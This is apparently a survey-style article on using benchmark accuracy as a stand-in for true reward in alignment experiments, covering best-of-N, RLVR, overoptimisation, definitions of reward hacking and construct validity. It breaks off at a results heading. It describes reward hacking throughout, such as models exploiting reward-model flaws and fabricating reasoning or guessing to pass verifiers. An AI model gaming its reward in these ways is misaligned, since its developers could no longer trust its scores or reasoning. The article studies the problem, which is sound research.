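# Benchmark accuracy as a stand-in for true reward in alignment experiments

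## True reward, proxy reward and benchmark accuracy

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. In much of the experimental work on language models, a researcher applies a method that should improve a model's responses and then has to find out whether it did. The true reward, or r*, measures how good a response is in the intended sense. Nobody can compute it for most requests, so many experiments instead use benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions on which the model's final answer matches an answer key.

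### From a question to a reward

A school mathematics problem can illustrate true reward, proxy reward and benchmark accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes one in which the solver must work out how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The four batches make 96 cookies, so the answer is 6.

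A language model writes its response one word fragment at a time and draws each fragment at random from a probability distribution. Taken as a whole, it is a distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and the name for this in reinforcement learning is a policy. The base policy is the model as it stands before any selection or further training. Because of the randomness, the same policy gives different responses to the same question. Suppose that four samples on Beth's problem come out like this:

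- Response A sets out each step and ends with 6.
- Response B gives the bare calculation and ends with 6.
- Response C is long, courteous and neatly formatted, takes a dozen to be ten, and ends with 5.
- Response D adds the four and the two and ends with 6.

A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually train it on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses, and training adjusts the model until the picked response tends to score higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of picking one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is one half when the scores are equal, and the chance of picking the higher-scoring response approaches one as the gap widens.

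In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

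Best-of-N is simpler and does not change the policy. It draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4 on Beth's problem, it returns A or B if the reward model is good, and C if the reward model has learned to reward length and polish. Increasing N makes the procedure optimise harder. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four samples and about 6 for a thousand.

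Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Here the verifier compares the final number with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so A, B and D get 1 and C gets 0.

### Why the true reward is missing

Developers want a chat assistant to be truthful, useful and safe, among other things, and the right mixture of these qualities changes with the request. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual reasons why developers cannot optimise this true reward, r*, directly: human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such as truthfulness do not reduce to a simple algorithm. Developers therefore optimise a proxy reward, a measurable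 score such as a reward model's output. The survey calls the difference between the true reward and the proxy reward the proxy gap.

The gap between proxy and true reward may be small on ordinary responses. However, optimisation favours the responses with the highest proxy scores, which include those the proxy overrates, such as C. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. To observe it, an experimenter needs to track both rewards, but ordinary alignment work has only the proxy.

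Human votes are the most direct way to supply the missing curve, since people can judge the optimised responses afresh. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that estimating human preference accurately takes many labels, that detecting small effects takes even more, and that fitting a curve means repeating the measurement at many points.

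"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores were treated as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao et al. trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured the gold score without further human labelling. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimisation beyond that point is overoptimisation. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, before testing it at up to N = 60,000.

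Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scaled the method up to a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising harder than the preference data can support therefore does not increase gold reward further, and may do harm.

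Gold models are inexpensive to query and can score any request, including a request for a poem. But a gold model is itself a reward model, with the flaws typical of reward models, so the experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. If both overrate length, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, and the experiment doesn't reveal the flaw. The reward models in the 2022 experiments all shared the GPT-3 architecture, which makes shared flaws more likely. The 2026 study drew its gold model and its proxies from different model families.

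Benchmark accuracy is the third substitute. The experimenter picks questions with known answers and sets r* to 1 if a response gives the known answer and to 0 otherwise. A policy's expected true reward on a question is then the probability that it answers correctly, and the average over all the questions is the policy's expected accuracy.

### Four benchmarks and where models stand on them

Four sets of questions recur in these experiments.

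GSM8K contains about 8,500 math word problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Solutions are graded only on the final number.

MMLU is much broader. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. In the original procedure, the model writes no solution. The grader takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next word. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers without special training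 scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One example in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven. The model must put its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer, standardises the notation so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same, and checks for an exact match. The problems are hard for people too. On a sample of 20, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

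MATH-500 is a by-product of Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) needing more problems to train their reward models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set and kept 500, drawn uniformly at random, for the test. Other researchers adopted the smaller set because it takes little compute to run.

All four benchmarks were difficult when they appeared, but the strongest models now score close to the maximum on them. The recent GSM8K figure below is from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which takes it from earlier work on correcting the benchmark's labels. The MMLU figure is from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the MATH-500 figure is from the evaluation company Vals AI's results page, *MATH 500* (2026).

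| Benchmark | Test questions | Early result | Later frontier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 20.6% (6-billion-parameter GPT-3 after fine-tuning, 2021) | About 99.9% after label correction (OpenAI's o1, December 2024 version) |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 43.9% (largest GPT-3, 2020) | Above 90% for several models |
| MATH | 5,000 | 3.0–6.9% (GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, 2021) | Largely replaced by MATH-500 |
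| MATH-500 | 500 | 78.2% (GPT-4 base model, best of 1,860 samples, 2023) | 96.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) |

There will be few newer entries. Vals AI has stopped running MATH-500 on new releases. As of August 2026, the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for them, although a missing score can also reflect cost or marketing. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), an audit of 158 benchmarks, classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Scores on a saturated benchmark cluster near the maximum and no longer distinguish one model from another.

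### Why the experiments use small models

Saturation harms alignment experiments more than it harms leaderboards. If nearly every response a model gives to Beth's problem is correct, it makes no difference which one the reward model selects, and a bad reward model looks as good as a good one. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the GSM8K test set yields about one wrong answer, so a drop to half that rate could not be distinguished from chance. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within one in a million takes around ten million queries.

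Small models still have room to improve on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4% on the Vals AI test. At that accuracy, the sampling error on 500 questions is a little over two percentage points, so an improvement of ten points stands out clearly. Small models also take little compute to run, which matters when an experiment calls for thousands of samples per question. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew 20,000 responses to every prompt from base policies of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

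Most of the evidence concerns models well behind the frontier, though there is slight evidence that the findings may carry over. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same size. But they compared only two sizes, both small by present standards, and used a gold model's scores as the true reward.

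Harder questions are the obvious remedy, but they saturate too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. To get more information from old questions, the same paper has a language model compare how two models solved the items that both got right. This predicted the models' ability on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that had only the saturated scores. However, the method reintroduces a learned judge, which is a drawback when benchmark accuracy is meant to stand in for true reward. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

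### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is appealing mainly because it needs no such judge. To grade response C, a program reads the last number and compares 5 with 6. This takes very little compute, and anyone who runs the same program on the same response gets the same grade. The response's courtesy and neat formatting don't affect the grade. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe how optimisation against learned reward models exploits an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, because people tended to approve of these during training. Similarly, MMLU uses multiple choice because free text had no standard metric.

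Benchmark accuracy has another advantage, especially in studies of overoptimisation. An answer key and a reward model come from different processes, so they have little reason to share faults. If the reward model's score rises while accuracy falls, as happened in some of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the divergence cannot be due to the quirks of a second reward model, as it could be if a gold model measured true reward.

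Accuracy is also part of what people want, whereas a gold score only estimates what they want. Someone who asks how many cookies each guest gets wants the right number, whatever else they may want. This argument is sound for questions of that type, but it gives much less support to conclusions about advice, summaries or refusals of dangerous requests, which have no answer key.

Even on arithmetic, the grade doesn't capture everything the researchers want. Response D earns full marks although it adds two numbers it has no reason to add, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading accepts such solutions. Repeating a grade also requires the same answer-reading code, because the program has to find the answer before it can check it. Vals AI found the code from the 2023 project much more reliable than the code from the original MATH paper, so two laboratories with different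 code can report different accuracies for identical responses.

### Accuracy as a yardstick and accuracy as a training reward

Experimenters use accuracy in two ways that are easy to confuse, because the number looks the same in both.

When accuracy is used as a yardstick, the method under test has no access to it, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Their theory has a true reward r*, unknown to the algorithm, and an imperfect reward model that the algorithm may query. Their experiments used GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, with four existing reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm used the reward model's scores to select a response from the base policy's samples. The answer key was used only afterwards to measure accuracy, which stood in for r*.

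When accuracy is used for training, it is the reward itself. This method, RLVR, became prominent with the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which every token of a response receives zero reward except the last, which receives the grade of the whole response. Maximising the expected reward is then the same as maximising expected accuracy on the training questions. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to one question and compares each grade with the group's average. For Beth's problem the average is three quarters, so training makes A, B and D, which scored above it, more probable and C, which scored below it, less probable.

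The same flaw has different consequences when accuracy is used to compare methods and when it is used to train a model. Suppose two selection methods each return a lucky answer like response D on 5% of the questions. Accuracy then overstates both methods by five points, and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison goes wrong only if one method returns more lucky answers than the other. This can happen, but nothing pushes either method towards it, because neither has the answer key. Training does create such pressure, because D earns the same reward as A. Wherever a shortcut is easier for the model to find than a sound solution, training can make the shortcut more frequent. Wang and colleagues list guessing, fabricated reasoning and misuse of tools among the habits that this kind of reward encourages. A flaw that affected a few responses at the start can therefore grow into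 a substantial part of the measured gain.

In practice, the two uses overlap a little. If researchers choose a method's settings by looking at accuracy, some information from the answer key reaches the method. Huang and colleagues, for instance, compared best-of-N at a fixed N with their own algorithm at the best value of one of its parameters. Tuning one parameter gives a method far less opportunity to exploit the key than thousands of training steps do, but it can still make the method look better than it is.

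Training on accuracy also means that accuracy is no longer independent evidence of how well the policy reasons. After RLVR, a higher score on fresh questions of the same type shows that the policy has become better at producing answers that the verifier accepts. To find out whether its reasoning also improved, an experimenter has to measure something that the training did not reward.

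## What makes a stand-in for reward valid

An experimenter can check whether a measurable stand-in agrees with the true reward on ordinary responses, whether the two still agree after a method has raised the stand-in's score, and whether the score measures what people think it measures. A stand-in can pass one check and fail another, so calling it "valid" means little without saying which check the evidence comes from.

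### Agreement on typical responses

The usual statistics compare the proxy with the true reward over a sample of responses. Correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between them. Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the true reward. It is the standard score for reward models and is unrelated to benchmark accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) defines it formally.

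These statistics are averages, so they mostly reflect common responses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to work by hand, in which a proxy called A scores a model's five possible outputs.

| Output | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Proxy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
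| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Proxy A gives a, b and c nearly the right reward but gives d and e far too much. Because d and e are rare, the statistics still look good. The mean squared error is 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.16 × 0.10² + 0.035 × 0.52² + 0.005 × 0.90², or about 0.016. The covariance of the two rewards is 0.1035 and their standard deviations are 0.339 and 0.328, so the correlation is 0.1035 / (0.339 × 0.328), or 0.93. When two random outputs differ, proxy A orders them correctly 94% of the time.

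### The same proxy under selection

Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest proxy score, so it returns a, b or c only if every draw is one of those three. Their combined probability is 0.96, so this happens with probability 0.96^N. The probability that every draw is a or b is 0.8^N, so best-of-N returns c with probability 0.96^N − 0.8^N. The same method gives the probabilities of the other outputs, using cumulative probabilities of 0.5 for a and 0.995 for a to d.

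For N = 8, the eighth powers of 0.5, 0.8, 0.96 and 0.995 are 0.0039, 0.1678, 0.7214 and 0.9607. Subtracting each from the next gives the second row of the table below. Multiplying that row by the true rewards and summing gives the expected true reward, 0.1639 × 0.50 + 0.5536 × 0.90 + 0.2393 × 0.40 + 0.0393 × 0.10 = 0.680. For N = 64, the 64th powers of 0.5 and 0.8 are practically zero, and those of 0.96 and 0.995 are 0.0733 and 0.7256. The expected true reward is then 0.0733 × 0.90 + 0.6523 × 0.40 + 0.2744 × 0.10 = 0.354.

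| N | a | b | c | d | e | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.3085 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.164 | 0.554 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.652 | 0.274 | 0.933 | 0.354 |

A single draw is a d or e only 4% of the time, but the chance of at least one is 28% with eight draws and 93% with 64. True reward peaks at N = 8, where the draws include c fairly reliably but don't often include d or e, which proxy A overrates. From N = 87 onwards, true reward is below the base policy's 0.3085, and it eventually falls to 0.10, the true reward of e. Among the outputs returned at N = 64, the correlation between proxy and true reward is close to −1. The figure of 0.93 was correct for the distribution before selection, but doesn't describe these outputs.

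In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has a low average error, but optimising it produces a policy far worse than the best available one. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes.

Checking correlation still excludes some bad proxies. Wahi's proxy B gives 0.90 to the worthless output a, which the model produces half the time. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is about −0.43, and selecting with it lowers the true reward from the start. Wahi chose all these numbers, so they are not evidence of how often real reward models fail under selection, though they prove that a well-correlated proxy can.

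### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either one does not count as opposite orders. Proxy A is hackable because best-of-64 scores higher than best-of-8 on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

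"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. Leaving terms out of the reward is therefore safe only if they cannot outweigh the terms that remain.

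Unhackable proxies almost disappear when policies can act at random, as when a robot cleans a room with some probability instead of either cleaning it or not. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, an unhackable pair either ranks every policy identically or includes a reward that is the same for every policy. In the simplest version of the proof, suppose that neither reward is constant and that the two never conflict, meaning that no policy beats another on one reward and loses to it on the other. Then one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Mix them by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore matches some mixture on the true reward and some mixture on the proxy. If these were different mixtures,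 one between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other. They must therefore be the same mixture, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

Language models sample their answers at random, so the theorem applies to benchmark accuracy. On the problem about Beth's cookies, a policy that always adds the four and the two has an accuracy of 100%. A tutor would prefer a policy that explains the solution properly but miscounts the dozen one time in twenty, even though its accuracy is only 95%. One such preference is enough to make accuracy hackable. The theorem also holds among policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

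For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This result suits the use of accuracy as a yardstick, where an experimenter compares a handful of methods and needs accuracy to rank only those correctly. It does not apply to training, which moves through a continuum of policies. Even for a handful of methods, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and accuracy may not be one.

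Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if optimising it could go wrong, even if it never does. It also counts a conflict between the proxy and the true reward when the policy with the lower proxy score is excellent but so unusual that no optimiser would find it.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a score that correlates with good results under that behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy optimised for average speed blocks the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrive.

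Their definition requires only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, best-of-64 with proxy A is not reward hacking, because its true reward of 0.354 is above the base policy's 0.3085, although it has lost most of the gain achieved with eight samples. Best-of-87 does count as reward hacking. Overoptimisation can therefore begin long before reward hacking in this sense, and an experiment that compares only the base and final policies will miss it.

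Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. With ρ for the correlation, and both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It grows quickly when a policy makes rare outputs common. For best-of-8 with proxy A, χ² is 2.95 and the proxy gain is 1.45 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a rise in true reward of 0.30, and the actual rise is 0.37. For best-of-64, χ² is 26.3 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.015, while the actual rise is 0.046. A high correlation therefore gives some protection, but only near the base policy.

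The bound suggests penalising χ² divergence during training instead of the usual KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy cut this to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. In their other environments, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward as an upper limit. They left this out for the language model because enough optimisation could hack the large reward model as well, which is a serious weakness in a stand-in for true reward.

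### Reward errors in training

Best-of-N finds rare errors because it draws many samples. Errors affect training differently, and some do no damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting, each output has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. They use this rule to work out the effects of different errors.

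| Error in the proxy | Effect on the true reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless the output is really the best one | The output loses probability anyway |
| A wrong score for an output the starting policy almost never gives | Harmless over a limited period of training | A tiny probability keeps its influence tiny |
| A low score for a mediocre output that is more common than the best one | Can help | The policy does not settle on the mediocre output |
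| A middling score for a bad output that is more common than the best one | Harmful | The policy lingers on the bad output |
| A higher score for a bad output than for the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up at the bad output |

Surprisingly, an error in the reward can help training. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and the rest −1. A policy trained on these exact rewards first concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and then stalled. When the mediocre output was scored at −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts with a low enough probability. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

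Whether a reward error matters depends on the optimization method as well as on the reward. A policy-gradient step weights each output by its probability, so errors on rare outputs can be harmless. In Wahi's example, two rare outputs cause all the harm because best-of-64 keeps only the top-scoring output. Even with policy gradients, the starting probability below which an error remains harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

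Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a partly correct response, a deliberate error that can help training. Shang and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas it learned both under right-or-wrong grading. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases in which only half marks worked.

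Even perfect agreement with the true reward is not always enough. Razin and colleagues show that a policy can improve more slowly with a reward model whose ranking accuracy is 100% than with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly identical scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so a model learns very little from questions it almost always or almost never gets right.

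Ranking accuracy is a weak predictor of how well a reward model will work in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward was sometimes negative, and it stayed below 0.4 even after they adjusted the accuracy measure not to penalize harmless errors.

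### Construct validity

All these comparisons assume the true reward is known. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure, and it matters most when nobody can observe that property directly. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire has to stand in for a trait such as openness to experience.

Researchers assess validity partly by checking which scores correlate. Convergent validity means that tests of the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other properties. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. A model that does well on MATH should also do well on FrontierMath, a much harder set. But if MATH scores predict results on a geography quiz just as well, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical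 ability rather than a general skill at benchmarks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that averaging several reasoning tests does not solve the problem. It proposes specifying in advance how reasoning should relate to abilities such as working memory, then checking whether the scores match.

Few benchmarks come with a thorough case that they measure what they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. About half the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty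 estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key was by far the most common grading method, at 81.3%. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. On 46 articles that were reviewed twice, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were fit for analysis. Benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models similarly, which is good convergent evidence. But benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed just as well. Desai and colleagues also predicted results on individual questions, assuming either that two benchmarks shared one ability or that each had its own. For a reasoning benchmark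 paired with a knowledge benchmark, assuming separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement for two reasoning benchmarks was 0.016, so this evidence does not distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others on the same topic, perhaps because each topic covers several different things. Some measured capability rather than safety. BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, includes questions in which two people go to the gym and the model has to say which one is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks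 than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Agreement between two multiple-choice benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than agreement between two benchmarks in different formats.

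Much of the overlap may come from general ability, which the study by Desai and colleagues does not remove. Kearns removed part of it by subtracting what model size could predict. This lowered the average correlation between 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems, from 0.64 to 0.48. In a conventional analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Kearns's own model, which includes size, split most of that variance between two factors of 41% and 36%. However, a version without size that applied the same mathematical transformation to the scores produced almost the same split, so the split is probably due to the transformation.

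These correlations are also limited evidence for alignment experiments because they compare different models, and a large model tends to beat a small one at nearly everything. An experiment on a reward model or a selection method usually holds the base policy fixed. Even if scores on two benchmarks rise together from small models to large ones, they may not rise together when best-of-N picks different responses from the same model.

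### From accuracy to true reward

Suppose a method raises accuracy on MATH, and the experimenter concludes that it would bring a chat assistant closer to what people want. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Results for a right-or-wrong reward carry over to graded rewards. Advice and summaries come in degrees of quality, and a reward of 0 or 1 may change how much depends on coverage, the probability that the base policy already gives to good responses.
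2. The score records correctness. The answer key has to be right, and the grader has to recognise a right answer.
3. Correctness reflects sound reasoning. As Wang and colleagues point out, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.
4. The reward under test caused the gain in score. Contamination or a change in answer format could raise the score as well.
5. Correctness moves with what people want. Otherwise a method could improve the answers to mathematics problems and leave everything else as it was, or make it worse.

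More modest conclusions require fewer of these conditions. The claim that a method gets more mathematics problems right requires only the second and fourth. The claim that it improves reasoning also requires the third, and a claim about alignment in general requires all five.

Accuracy can be a poor stand-in for reward even if each premise is roughly true. If accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with sound reasoning, and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.8 with what people want, accuracy's correlation with what people want could still be as low as 0.28. Evidence for each link therefore cannot replace a direct comparison of accuracy with human judgement.

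## Accuracy as the true reward in best-of-N experiments

Huang and colleagues used accuracy to measure how well best-of-N works when an imperfect reward model selects from thousands of responses. In some of their experiments, the selected answers became less accurate than answers picked at random. Two later groups reused most of their protocol. A third group used other models and smaller values of N, and found that accuracy rarely fell.

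### The protocol

The experiment has six steps.

1. Choose questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues took the GSM8K test set, the college mathematics and college chemistry parts of MMLU (about 100 questions each), and 512 random questions from the MATH test set.
2. Draw about 20,000 responses to each question from the base policy at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives no worked examples.
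3. Score the responses with a reward model.
4. Take a random subset of N responses and let the selection method return one of them, using only the scores.
5. Grade the returned response. Its true reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 fifty times and average the grades for each question, then average over the questions. The standard error comes from the variation between questions.

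The four reward models, from smallest to largest, are OASST (1.4 billion parameters, from the OpenAssistant project), Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM. The base policies include Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B.

All values of N, reward models and selection methods use the same pool of responses, so none of them benefits from a luckier set. Sharing a pool also limits how much precision the fifty repeats can add. At N = 8,192, each subset contains at least a third of the pool, so the pool's highest-scoring response is selected in at least a third of the repeats. Precision therefore depends mostly on the number of questions, and the results for MMLU, with only about 200 questions, have the widest margins of error.

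### The pessimistic method

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, however small its lead and however rare the response. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much a high score can raise a response's chance of selection. The method is pessimistic in that it allows for the possibility that a very high score on a rare response is a mistake.

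The method discards every response that scores below a threshold, λ, and gives each remaining response the weight (score − λ)/β, where β is a number the experimenter chooses. It sets λ so that the weights average 1 over the sampled responses. It then goes through the responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Lowering β raises the threshold, which favours the top scores and moves the choice further from the base policy. In the limit of many samples, this rule maximises the expected score minus β times a χ² penalty for moving away from the base policy.

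Wahi's example with five outputs shows the effect. Proxy A scores outputs a to e at 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, but c is the best output, and d and e are rare outputs with inflated scores. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.40, so a drops out, b barely passes, and c gets a weight of about 4. Outputs d and e get higher weights, 5.2 and 6.0, but not high enough to make up for their rarity.

| β | a | b | c | d | e | Expected true reward |
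|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.345 | 0.240 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.639 | 0.182 | 0.030 | 0.726 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.504 | 0.112 | 0.558 |

Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 0.680 with N = 8 and fell to 0.354 at N = 64. The pessimistic method did better than both at β = 0.1 but worse than best-of-8 at β = 0.01, so the experimenter still has to choose β well. However, its figures in the table do not depend on N, and drawing more responses only brings the method closer to them.

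Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed β and a large enough N, the method's guaranteed performance does not get worse as N grows, while the true reward of best-of-N can fall a long way. The guarantee is a lower bound, so accuracy that starts above it may still fall slightly. The experiments departed from the theory only when the method accepted none of the N responses. The experimenters then returned the best-of-N choice, which caused a small dip in accuracy at low values of β.

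### Results for Phi-3-Mini

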